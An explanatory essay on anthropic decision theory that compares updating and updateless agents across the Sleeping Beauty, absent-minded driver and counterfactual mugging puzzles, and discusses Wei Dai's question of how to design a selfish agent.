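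A decider who expects $910 from "yea" is therefore counting the other deciders twice, once when she raises the probability of tails to 90% and again when she treats the whole $1,000 as the result of her own choice. One reader suggested dividing the credit for each donation among the people who decided on it. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to each decider, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so "nay" is again the better choice.

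Another way to avoid counting twice is to keep the 90% and treat the other deciders' answers as fixed. This doesn't settle what to do, because your best answer is whatever you expect the others to say, and they are in the same position. If you expect them to say "yea", saying "yea" is worth $910 and saying "nay" only $70, since on tails your answer would differ from theirs. If you expect them to say "nay", saying "nay" is worth $700 and saying "yea" only $10.

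Sometimes the notebooks do give the right answer. Suppose the organiser instead sells each decider her own ticket that pays $1 on tails. Nine deciders now win nine prizes on tails, so a total utilitarian's policy of buying breaks even when ½ × 9(1 − x) equals ½ × x, which is at 90 cents. An updating decider who thought only of her own ticket would pay the same price. But if the whole group buys a single ticket, the break-even price is 50 cents. The prior is the same in both cases, and the prices differ because the stakes grow with the number of deciders only when each buys her own ticket.

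The same double counting is possible in the incubator. A total utilitarian who updates by SIA gives tails 2/3. If she also counts both tickets on tails, she buys at any price x below 80p, because ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) is then positive. At 75p, a policy of buying loses 12.5p on average.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) disputes that this is a mistake, arguing that an agent can reasonably consider both how likely a world is and how many people in it will act as she does. On this view, an agent who has the chance beforehand should commit to the policy with the best results. An agent who made no commitment should act on what she now believes, because the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. The ten people would therefore promise to say "nay" if they could meet before the toss, and otherwise would say "yea".

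This position is consistent, and calling the $910 a miscalculation doesn't refute it. But under it, ten people with the same goal can expect to raise $150 less because they had no chance to talk. UDT avoids that loss because its agents follow the policy they would have agreed on if they had talked.

### A huge universe and a short future

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is a well-known objection to SIA. Physicists have two theories that seem equally likely, one of which implies a vastly larger number of observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. SIA already makes the larger universe almost certain, because it contains so many more people who could be in their situation.

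Armstrong asks how the philosopher should bet. In his simplest case, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion. If they are total utilitarians, each will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one that she lives in the larger universe, because they all make the same bet and a win there happens a trillion trillion times. An average utilitarian who cares only about the philosophers will bet at even odds, because the average win is the same size however many philosophers win. Armstrong says selfish philosophers will too.

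Armstrong thinks that this makes the total utilitarian's bets no stranger than other gambles that expected utility favours because the stakes are enormous. The bets are still extreme. Suppose the experiment, which errs one time in a million, points to the smaller universe. In the larger universe it would still mislead about a million trillion philosophers on average, far more than the single one in the smaller universe. Total utilitarians should therefore keep betting on the larger universe, just as the original philosopher did.

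The Doomsday argument starts from SSA. If humanity lasts a long time, most people who will ever live haven't been born yet, and we are surprisingly early. If it ends soon, our position is unremarkable. SSA therefore raises the probability that humanity will end soon.

Armstrong turns this, too, into a choice between two tickets. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event happens. Both events have probability *p*. The total number of humans who ever live will be a large number Ω if humanity survives and a smaller number ω if it doesn't. An average utilitarian divides the prize by that total, so the survival ticket is worth p/Ω to her. The other ticket is worth p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω], because it might pay out when the total is only ω.

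If *p* is 1/2 and Ω is ten times ω, an average utilitarian values the unrelated ticket 5.5 times as much as the survival ticket, though each has the same chance of paying. She gives humanity's survival a probability of exactly 1/2, but an observer might conclude from her valuations that she expects humanity to die out. A total utilitarian values the two tickets equally. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of doom is just a quirk of average utilitarianism. This explains the choice between tickets well, but someone who wants to know how long humanity will last may feel that it doesn't address their question.

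### Questions about value in place of questions about fact

Dai thinks UDT changes the subject in this way generally. In *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, he claims UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In his version of Bostrom's story, the larger universe has a trillion times as many people as the smaller. The physicists' experiment costs a dollar. If they skip it and wrongly assume the universe is the larger one, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills someone.

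A UDT agent still considers the two theories equally likely. But a trillion times as many instances of the agent make the decision in the larger universe, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. While an SIA reasoner would ask how probable the larger universe is, the UDT agent has to ask whether many tiny savings can outweigh a death, a question moral philosophers debated long before UDT.

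Dai sees three possible responses. People with firm views about anthropic probability could adjust their ethics to match, and people with firm ethical views could do the reverse. Or people could deny that the two subjects should be so closely connected. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two.

Several readers preferred the third. One argued that ethics should rest on beliefs about the world, not the other way round. Another complained that UDT corrects some mistakes but leaves the hard questions to a "preference" that nobody has specified. DiGiovanni makes a related objection to choosing an updating rule by how well it leads people to bet. You would then have to change how you form beliefs whenever you became more or less altruistic, and he can't think of another subject where that would make sense.

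These objections count against treating the 67p price as a belief that tails has probability 2/3, but UDT doesn't require that. The average and total utilitarians can agree about every probability in the prior and still pay different prices. If one of them wonders after her purchase how the coin landed, UDT doesn't provide an answer.

Infinite cases also fit Dai's claim. A reader of his post imagined an endless list of theories, each half as likely as the one before but with a trillion times as many observers. SIA can't assign sensible probabilities here, because the expected number of observers is infinite. Armstrong points out that ADT still works if the agents' utilities are bounded, meaning there is a fixed limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. A total utilitarian's utility has no such limit, so she still gets infinite sums, but now because of her values rather than her beliefs.

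Repeated experiments pose a more serious challenge to Dai's claim. If people went through many copying experiments, they would find that some things happened to them more often than others. It is hard to see how those frequencies could depend on anybody's ethics.

Armstrong answers that there are two ways to count. If the incubator runs 1,000 times, the coin will land tails in about half of the runs, but about two-thirds of the people created will be in tails runs. An outside observer could check both frequencies, but they don't settle which one should guide a bet, which is the old question of whether a run with two people counts once or twice.

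This answer is less satisfying for somebody who remembers earlier experiments, since she can consult her own record. In *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, cousin_it describes such a game. Each round, every player splits into 100 copies if an event with odds of 1 to 10 happens, and remains a single person otherwise. Before each round, the player chooses between a dollar for every copy if the event happens and a dollar if it doesn't. An SIA reasoner gives odds of 10 to 1 that she will find herself among the copies, and an SSA reasoner gives odds of 10 to 1 that she won't.

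Suppose a player starts out thinking that SIA and SSA are equally likely to be right, and after eight rounds she remembers being copied in five and not in three. Each round with copying favours SIA by 10 to 1, and each round without it favours SSA by 10 to 1, so the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of SIA. It seems natural for her to bet on being copied again.

A UDT agent can act in the same way without updating. Suppose its utility function gives each copy at the end of the game a fixed weight, the average of the probabilities that SSA and SIA assign to ending up as that copy. An agent that remembers that it was usually copied knows that its next choice mainly affects descendants whose weight comes from SIA, so its policy is to bet on being copied. An agent that remembers that it usually wasn't copied bets against it. Both behave as if they had learned which rule was true, though their utility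 function never changes.

According to cousin_it, this undermines the forum's popular view that anthropic questions have no unique answer, since our own past might already favour SSA or SIA. But a reply to *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* pointed out that other weights could make the agents appear to learn almost anything. If a utility function valued money for copies with one history but not for copies whose histories continued from there, the agents would seem to change their minds in ways that no rule of probability allows. The agents in cousin_it's game act like good learners because their weights, which are part of what they value, come from two ordinary rules of probability.

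A reader also asked whether someone could really play this game to find out which rule is true. The answer was yes, once people can copy minds, but the players wouldn't agree on the result. If many people played, most of those alive at the end would remember being copied repeatedly and would believe SIA, while most of the original players would have descendants who mostly believed SSA.

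## Can agents that do update reach the same policy?

The deciders in Psy-Kosh's game raised less for charity because they updated on being deciders and also took credit for one another's answers. An agent that did only one of these things might do as well as a UDT agent. In that case, an agent whose copies share its goal wouldn't need to become updateless, but only to match how it forms beliefs to how it weighs its choices. Game theorists came to this question in the 1990s through a puzzle about a forgetful driver.

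### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

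If he can't randomise, he has only two policies. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, it is equally likely, given his plan, to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to drop the plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he already knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

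He can do better by leaving the choice partly to chance. Suppose his policy is to continue with probability *q* at every intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability q(1 − q), and he ends up at the motel with probability q². From the bar, the policy is worth

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an encyclopedia-style page, finds the best policy by setting the slope of this curve, 4 − 6q, to zero. The driver should continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. A UDT agent that can randomise follows this policy, since there is only one observation and UDT maximises the sum above.

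Unfortunately, the trouble comes back when he reaches an intersection. In 300 trips under this policy, he would stop at the first intersection 300 times and at the second 200 times. An SIA-style reasoner therefore gives credence 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he also assumes that whatever probability he picks now, he will use at the other intersection too. Then he values *q* at

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

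which is highest when *q* is 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 is worth only 1.6. But if he were the sort of driver who continues a third of the time, he would seldom reach the second intersection, so his credences would be wrong and he would have to start again. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. From the bar, that is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he started with.

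He has made the same mistake as the deciders. He gives extra weight to the trips on which he passes two intersections, and then treats his present choice as determining what happens at both.

### Changing one turn at a time

A CDT driver keeps the same credences but takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, which comes to 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first intersection, he expects to exit at the second a third of the time and reach the motel otherwise, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. So continuing is worth

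3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change the policy he chose in the bar. His expected payoff is now 8/5, higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, because it is an average over intersections rather than trips. All his winnings come from trips that reach both intersections, and this average counts those trips twice.

The match between the two calculations isn't a coincidence. For any policy *q*, his credence in the first intersection is 1/(1 + q), and in the second q/(1 + q). Continuing is worth 4 − 3q more than exiting at the first, and 3 less at the second. On average, the advantage of continuing is

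(4 − 3q)/(1 + q) − 3q/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

The numerator of this fraction is the slope that the driver faced when planning at the bar. He therefore prefers to continue exactly when a slightly higher *q* would have been a better plan, and he is indifferent when no small change in *q* would improve the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best policy passes this test in every problem of this kind, with any number of intersections, observations and acts, but they were still unsure whether this resolves the paradox. They found it plausible that a driver should treat his other turns as fixed, and also plausible that he should expect to repeat whatever he does now. They also suggested that ordinary expected utility might not apply here, because it assumes that the possible states of the world are independent of the agent's acts, and whether the driver is at the second intersection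 depends on what he did at the first.

Aumann, Hart and Perry were more confident. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, they replied that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no paradox. According to *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), they found that any policy that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting. The newer paper finds a similar result for two people bargaining when one is absent-minded. The equilibria are the same whether the absent-minded bargainer commits in advance to a probability of accepting an offer or decides when she receives it.

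### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

Sleeping Beauty needs no random device, so her bets make the possible pairings easier to compare. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look good to an agent when she takes them but together lose her money whatever happens. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* paraphrases one from Briggs's paper *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), and it is easier to follow with round numbers.

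On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. It is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. On each waking, she can take a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she accepts it whenever she wakes, she wins $12 on tails. Together with the Sunday bet, that leaves her $2 down whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described a bet that tempts a different kind of agent. Each time Beauty wakes, she is offered a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She wakes twice on tails, so if she always accepts, she loses $2 on tails and an average of 45 cents overall. If a bookmaker adds a Sunday bet that loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.60 on tails, she loses 40 cents either way.

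The table shows how much each kind of agent values accepting the waking bet. On tails, a CDT agent counts only the bet in front of her, while an EDT agent counts both.

| Value of accepting on waking | Briggs's bet | Piccione and Rubinstein's bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA (tails 2/3) | −$2.33 | −$0.30 |
| EDT with SSA (tails 1/2) | −$3.50 | −$0.45 |
| EDT with SIA (tails 2/3) | +$1.67 | −$0.97 |
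| CDT with SSA (tails 1/2) | −$6.50 | +$0.05 |
| Policy of accepting, as judged on Sunday | −$3.50 | −$0.45 |

EDT with SSA and CDT with SIA refuse both bets, as UDT does. EDT with SSA also reproduces the Sunday figures. CDT with SIA gives two-thirds of those figures, because it values the policy per waking and Beauty wakes one and a half times on average. EDT with SIA counts the second waking in both the credence and the stakes, so it accepts Briggs's bet. CDT with SSA never counts the second waking, so it accepts the other bet.

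This helps explain why betting arguments haven't settled the dispute between halfers and thirders. Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers, but according to *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Briggs pointed out that it works only against halfers who are also causal decision theorists. The paper defends 1/2, so it concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty, but a thirder could equally conclude that EDT is the wrong one.

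The same pairings work for the driver. Every trip passes at least one intersection, so a driver who uses SSA learns nothing about how his trip will go by reaching one. If he also follows EDT, he chooses q to maximize 4q − 3q², which again gives 2/3. The other two pairings do slightly worse. EDT with SIA continues about 53% of the time, for an expected payoff of 1.28 as calculated at the bar, and CDT with SSA continues about 74% of the time, for 1.32.

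But not every halfer is safe with EDT. Lewis's kind of halfer raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Suppose she takes a Sunday bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $11 on tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she will also take a bet that wins $7 on heads and loses $12 on tails. Together, the two bets lose her $3 on heads and $1 on tails. A "double halfer", as Schwarz calls her, stays at 1/2 after learning the day and refuses the second bet. She gets this credence from SSA with a *minimal* reference class, which contains only observers with exactly her evidence. An observation then rules out the worlds where nobody makes it and changes nothing else.

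In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) extend thirding and double halving to any problem in which a single agent forgets things. An ex ante optimal policy (one that is best as judged before any observation) is an equilibrium both for CDT with generalised thirding and for EDT with generalised double halving. A policy is an equilibrium here if the agent never wants to depart from it at any one observation, assuming it follows the policy at the others.

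### Stable but worse policies

The theorem shows that an updating agent who is already following the best policy can keep following it, but doesn't guarantee that she will find it. For example, suppose the driver's payoffs are 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel. The best policy is always to continue. But a CDT driver who expects himself to exit every time is sure that he is at the first intersection. Exiting gets him 1, while continuing takes him to the second intersection, where he expects to exit and get 0. So he exits, as he expected.

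The deciders can get stuck on "yea" in the same way if each takes the others' answers as given.

EDT avoids both of these traps because all the decisions follow the same observation and the agent expects them to change together, but it can still fall into others. Suppose you press a red or a green button in the morning and again in the afternoon, by which time you have forgotten what you pressed. You get $2 for green twice, $1 for red twice and nothing otherwise. You can tell morning from afternoon, so even on EDT your choice in one needn't be evidence about the other. If you expect to press red in the afternoon, you should press red in the morning, and if you expect that you pressed red in the morning, you should press red in the afternoon. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example. UDT1.1 compares all four policies and picks green twice, much as it did when it chose between $10 and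 $20.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) explains that every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but the reverse needn't hold. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if the agent never makes the same observation twice in one run of events. If there is only one observation to plan for, as with the driver, every EDT equilibrium is optimal.

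One reason to settle for an equilibrium is that the best policy can be very hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard, even with a single observation and at most three moves from start to finish, so probably no method is fast on every large problem. CDT equilibria are the policies at which no small adjustment gives a first-order improvement, so a computer can look for one by starting with any policy and improving it a little at a time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) develops algorithms of this kind. Computer scientists care about such problems partly because they sometimes want programs to forget. One example is a driving assistant that has to judge how skilled the human driver is but isn't allowed to store information about them.

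Adding an opponent widens the gap between policies that can't be improved by changing one decision and policies the agent would choose as a whole. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before kicking. She can score only if she picks the same side both times and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If both players pick sides at random, she can't do better by changing only one of her decisions. But her two picks differ half the time, so she would do better to pick left both times. If she always did that, the goalkeeper would learn to jump left. No pair of policies is stable when each player can revise a whole policy. By contrast, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that equilibria between the separate decision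 points always exist.

### Copies who see different things

EDT with minimal-reference-class SSA counts the copies once as long as "agents who have my evidence" and "agents who will act as I do" are the same group. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that it can fail when the groups differ. He considers agents whose information differs but is "symmetric", so that one agent's action is still good evidence about the other's.

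Coloured walls are enough to cause the problem. Suppose Beauty wakes once on heads, in a blue or yellow room chosen at random, and twice on tails, once in each room. When she sees blue, she rules out heads with yellow walls, which had a prior probability of 1/4, so her probability of tails becomes 2/3. Her situation in the yellow room would differ only in colour, so she expects to make the same choice there. She counts both wins on tails, accepts Briggs's bet, and loses $2 for certain. An agent using CDT with SIA also assigns tails a probability of 2/3 but counts only one win, so she refuses the bet.

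DiGiovanni describes a failure in the other direction. Ten people wait in separate cubicles, and God tosses a coin. On heads, God gives a red jacket to one of them at random, and on tails to all ten. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet, which in one version wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose you have a red jacket and care only about your own money. On the minimal rule you don't update, because somebody was going to get a red jacket either way, so the bet seems to be worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. But before the toss, you had a 1 in 20 chance of being offered the bet and winning, and a 1 in 2 chance of being offered it and losing, so a policy of accepting was worth −25 cents to you. Someone who updated on the jacket would put the probability of heads at 1/11 and refuse.

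If you cared equally about all ten and knew that you would all decide alike, you would count $10 of losses on tails and refuse without updating. *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that EDT with the minimal rule is ex ante optimal under two conditions. According to DiGiovanni, these are that you have this kind of equal concern and that the agents who share your evidence are exactly those who act as you do.

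### Is a sure loss a reason to stop updating?

DiGiovanni uses these failures to defend the pairing that Briggs's bets exploit. He argues that if not updating can also lead an EDT agent into a sure loss, then avoiding sure losses isn't a reason to prefer not updating. A reader of his post replied that a flaw in a theory doesn't justify adding more flaws to it.

His main argument, that an agent who made no commitment should act on what she now believes, does not depend on the parallel. On Sunday, Beauty would commit herself to taking only the first bet if she could. If she can't, she will judge the second bet to be a good one when she wakes. The loss comes from the two bets combined, which she never chooses as a pair.

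He also denies that beliefs serve only to guide bets. If your life consisted of a single decision, no bookmaker could exploit you over time, but you would still want sensible beliefs. In his view, the case for updating depends on how likely you think you were to exist. If you think more observers made your existence more likely, you get SIA. If you think you would have existed in any suitable world and could have been any of the observers in it, you get SSA with a wide reference class.

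The same reader compared combining EDT with SIA to mixing purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you add it both times you don't get purple. Similarly, you can allow for Beauty's second waking by raising either the probability of tails or the stakes, but not both. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is a theory about what to believe and EDT is a theory about what to do, so they don't do the same job. He added that ex ante optimality isn't his goal. The reader held that correct odds are the ones that systematically lead to winning. By then they disagreed about whether an agent who has already woken up should care how her policy looked on Sunday, which calculations about the bets can't settle.

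Dai raised a different worry. An agent that expects its later selves to update against its wishes has reason to stop them, if it can. Over time, most agents would then have an ancestor who had fixed their prior. It seemed odd to him that updating could be the philosophically correct way to reason if almost no agent did it. DiGiovanni didn't find this odd, because those agents would have been bound by a predecessor not to update, and he hasn't been.

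Dai then asked which prior a person should go back to. Suppose you resolve today that if you ever become convinced of updatelessness, you will adopt the prior you have now. If you do become convinced, you might think that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen had you known about the idea, and that it was only an accident that you didn't. You could then adopt your fifteen-year-old self's prior. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical earlier self, which isn't his point of view now.

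His position is consistent, but the earlier results make it less necessary for anyone who mainly wants to keep SIA. A thirder can keep her credences and avoid Briggs's loss by following CDT. The drawback is that she then takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses Omega's request for $100.

Even that drawback may be avoidable. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that a predictor might work by simulating you. You may be the simulation when you face the two boxes. If so, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If you assign probability ½ to being the simulation, one-boxing gains ½ × $1,000,000 in expectation and gives up ½ × $1,000.

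The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega, on heads, simulates you being told that the coin landed tails. There is one agent in your situation on heads and one on tails, so SIA gives you a probability of 1/2 of being each. Paying then has an expected gain of $4,950, the same as under UDT.

But this requires the simulation to want the real person to have the money. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from Omega's $10,000. The theorems about forgetful agents depend on the same kind of assumption. Piccione and Rubinstein treat the agent at each observation as a separate player but give every player the same payoffs, so the driver at the first intersection and the driver at the second both want the man to get home.

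The Monday Beauty and the Tuesday Beauty don't agree in this way about their chocolates if each cares only about herself. Once the Monday Beauty knows that the coin landed tails and that it is Monday, halfers and thirders agree on what her credences should be. She is then certain of everything that matters to the trade, but she still prefers to keep her chocolate.

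## Can these payoffs express a selfish preference?

The Monday Beauty wants the chocolate to go to *her*, but UDT's formula has no term for "her". Its utility function U assigns each world history a payoff from an outside perspective, so the payoff doesn't depend on who in that history is evaluating it.

A reply under Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* illustrates the difficulty with an example. Somebody copies you and then offers one of the two resulting people, Left, a choice between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other person, Right.

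| What Left does | Left gets | Right gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Gives | 0 | 2 |

If both are selfish, Left prefers the history in which she keeps the unit, and Right prefers the history in which Left gives. No single U can match both rankings. U assigns one number to each history, and copying an agent also copies its utility function, so both copies prefer the history with the higher number.

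A UDT agent can still have favourites. If its U counts a unit for Left ten times as heavily as a unit for Right, it ranks keeping above giving. But Right has the same U, so she also wants Left to keep the unit. She would give up nine units of her own to get Left one more.

In a 2014 comment on Benya's SUDT, Dai wrote that two copies of a UDT agent agree about how much Left matters compared with Right, whereas two copies of a typical selfish human would each care more about herself. He concluded that UDT is incompatible with selfishness, and said he was no longer sure that UDT gives the right answer in counterfactual mugging.

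His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists this problem first of seven. He says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming, through the "type signature" of its utility function, that the agent has no such values. In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. UDT's utility function takes a history. A selfish one would have to take both a history and a person in it, so that the history in which Left keeps the unit is worth 1 from Left's position and 0 from Right's.

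The same pair of copies shows why he calls such values inconsistent. Suppose that before the copying, you think you are equally likely to end up as either person. If Left keeps the unit, that is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to you, and if she gives it away, that is worth ½ × 2 = 1. So you want Left to give it away, but Left wants to keep it, even though she has your character and memories.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the theory's view as "You're all your copies at once", at least until you learn which one you are. This view suits someone who wants the same thing as her copies. But Left already knows which copy she is, and knowing it has changed what she wants.

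### An agent that values its own perceptions

Humans seem to be at least partly selfish, so Dai asks in *Where do selfish values come from?* how anyone could build such an agent. He finds three possible designs in existing theory, one of which is an agent whose utility depends only on what it perceives.

His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI receives a stream of perceptions, some of which are rewards. It considers every computer program that could be producing the stream, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any program that contradicts what AIXI has perceived. Then it takes the action that leads to the most reward on average.

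This design handles the copies just as ordinary selfishness does. Left perceives her own pleasure but not Right's, so she keeps the unit, and Right would do the same in her place. They use the same function from perceptions to numbers, but each applies it to her own perceptions. One reader thought there was no mystery, because you are only "plumbed into" your own nervous system. Dai answered that this idea was already on his list and led to problems he didn't know how to solve.

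One problem is that people care about things they can't perceive. Another reader gives the example of wanting ducks in the pond near where he grew up. He doesn't just want to *think* there are many ducks. If he did, he could take drugs and be satisfied. A selfish person might feel the same way about her own savings or health, but a utility function that depends only on her perceptions would assign the same value to real savings and a convincing fake bank statement.

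Dai has counterfactual mugging in mind, where he says this design refuses to pay. A much simplified AIXI, which considers only a heads environment and a tails environment, refuses because, like any other agent that updates, it discards the heads environment once it learns that the coin landed tails.

It is less clear whether the full AIXI would refuse. It works with programs that generate perceptions, and nobody has said how to describe Omega's game to it in those terms. Many different programs fit what it has perceived after tails, so its choice depends on their relative weights. No computer can run AIXI, but AIXI considers only programs that a computer could run, so it can't find itself in any world it considers or correctly model a copy of itself that Omega is running. The commenter who raised this last point conceded that AIXI's behaviour depends on exactly how one specifies both the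 problem and AIXI.

Somebody else proposed a repair in which the agent maximises its revenue across all its copies in the multiverse, including any in universes where the coin landed heads. But Omega could use the quadrillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit is the same in every universe, so no copy of the agent would collect the prize, yet before the agent learned the digit, committing to pay would still have been a good idea.

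Two features of this design are separable, and only one causes the refusal. An agent could care solely about its own perceptions and still choose its policy using the prior. It would pay Omega, since on heads it would perceive itself receiving $10,000. But it couldn't handle the copies without further instructions, because a history in which somebody has copied it contains two streams of perceptions, and the formula requires one number.

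### An agent with a description of its owner

Dai's next design gives the agent a fixed utility function U over world histories. From the moment the agent is created, U includes a detailed description of it and measures the welfare of whoever fits that description. UDT can use U unchanged because whether someone fits the description is a fact about the world that can be stated without the word "me".

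This agent pays Omega. The same person fits the description whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the formula includes both the $10,000 and the $100, and paying is worth $4,950 on average, as before. This result depends on the description using only facts from before the toss. If it included "has seen the coin land tails", nobody in the heads world would fit it, and the agent would refuse to pay.

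This design fails to be selfish once you are copied, because a description that fitted you before the copying fits Left and Right equally well afterwards. If U adds up the welfare of everyone who fits the description, giving is worth 2 and keeping is worth 1, so Left gives. You wanted this before the copying, but Left is now what Armstrong calls a copy-altruist.

According to a test proposed in the discussion, a purely selfish agent's expected utility shouldn't change if its actions stay the same and only other people's utilities change. The agent passes this test before it is copied but fails afterward, because a change in Right's pleasure then affects Left's utility exactly as much as a change in Left's own. The person who proposed the test thought that selfishness in this sense fits within Dai's second design, which seems right as long as only one person matches the description.

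Adding detail to the description doesn't help. If it mentions the room on the left, only Left fits it, and she keeps the unit, as a selfish person would. But Right has the same utility function, so she cares about Left and not at all about herself.

This difficulty is familiar in the philosophy of language. Morgan (2023) quotes as fairly standard the claim that nobody can turn an indexical thought into a non-indexical one without changing its cognitive significance. For example, Perry's hikers agreed about the bear but acted differently.

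A commenter on Dai's 2023 post suggested a cleverer description, "the original". An agent that isn't sure whether it is the original or a copy follows the original's interests. This works well if Omega predicts by simulating the agent, because the simulation would then pay for the sake of the real person who stands to get $10,000. Dai wasn't sure that "the original" is always well defined. The commenter replied that the agent could use the rule where it is, and otherwise ask whom the original would have named as a successor. But with Left and Right, the person before the copying might well name both, which would make the agent a copy-altruist again.

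Dai's more basic reason to doubt that the design describes us is that humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

### An agent that cares about fewer people as it learns more

The remaining design changes its utility function. Dai imagines a variant of UDT that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. After enough observations, it cares about hardly anyone but itself.

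In counterfactual mugging, once this agent sees the coin land tails, it stops caring about whoever sees it land heads. It still assigns heads a probability of ½, but the $10,000 goes to somebody it doesn't care about. Paying is therefore worth ½ × 0 − ½ × $100 = −$50, and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses, just as the simplified AIXI does. Both give the heads world no weight, AIXI because it considers that world impossible and this agent because it no longer cares about anyone there.

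The copies also behave selfishly, but only once they have seen different things. Hearing the offer is enough, because Right doesn't hear it. As soon as Left hears it, she stops caring about Right and keeps the unit.

| Design | Omega asks for $100 | Left chooses | Does each copy favour herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values its own perceptions, and updates | Refuses | Keeps | Yes |
| Fixed description of the agent | Pays | Gives | No |
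| Narrows with each observation | Refuses | Keeps | Only after they observe different things |

The last cell departs from ordinary selfishness. As long as Left and Right lie in identical rooms with identical memories, each cares about the other as much as about herself. A selfish person would presumably still want any chocolate to arrive in her own room. The same rule would also require her to care about a perfect duplicate in a distant galaxy while their lives matched.

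Dai's sketch also leaves cases involving memory loss unclear. The Monday Beauty learns that it is Monday. The Tuesday Beauty has forgotten learning this, so it is hard to say whether she still counts as having made the observation.

Another commenter read this design differently, suggesting that perhaps the agent's goal never changes and "selfishness" is a label for something it knows only incompletely. With each observation, the agent then learns more about which agent it was supposed to benefit all along. The commenter thought that this more or less turns the narrowing agent into one with a fixed description. But Left concludes from her observations that she was meant to benefit Left, and Right concludes from hers that she was meant to benefit Right. They can't both be learning the content of one fixed function from histories to numbers, so the label must already contain a hidden reference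 to "me".

One reader wondered whether people have selfish values at all, or just an unspoken false belief that other people's experiences aren't real in the way their own are. The two would be hard to tell apart from behaviour, much as the two ways of ignoring the heads world are. But a well-informed agent would drop a false belief, and Left could know that Right's pleasure is real and still prefer her own.

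### Pointing without describing

Dai's worry about human brains assumes that a selfish creature needs a description of itself. A commenter objected that it needs only a way to point to itself, like a file offset, which is a number that gives the position of some data in a file. The offset contains no information about the data itself. If you move the whole computer across the room, the offset still leads to the same data, but the same offset on a computer with different files leads to something else.

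A brain could hold a preference of this kind, such as "feed the body that this brain is in", without containing a description of that body. Another reply added that an instinctive sense of yourself is enough to point to a detailed description without being one, and that your memories or past brain states could provide the detail if you ever needed it. Evolution could easily produce such pointers, since creatures that look after their own bodies tend to survive. Dai accepted that evolution made us selfish, but he was asking what sort of decision procedure it had given us.

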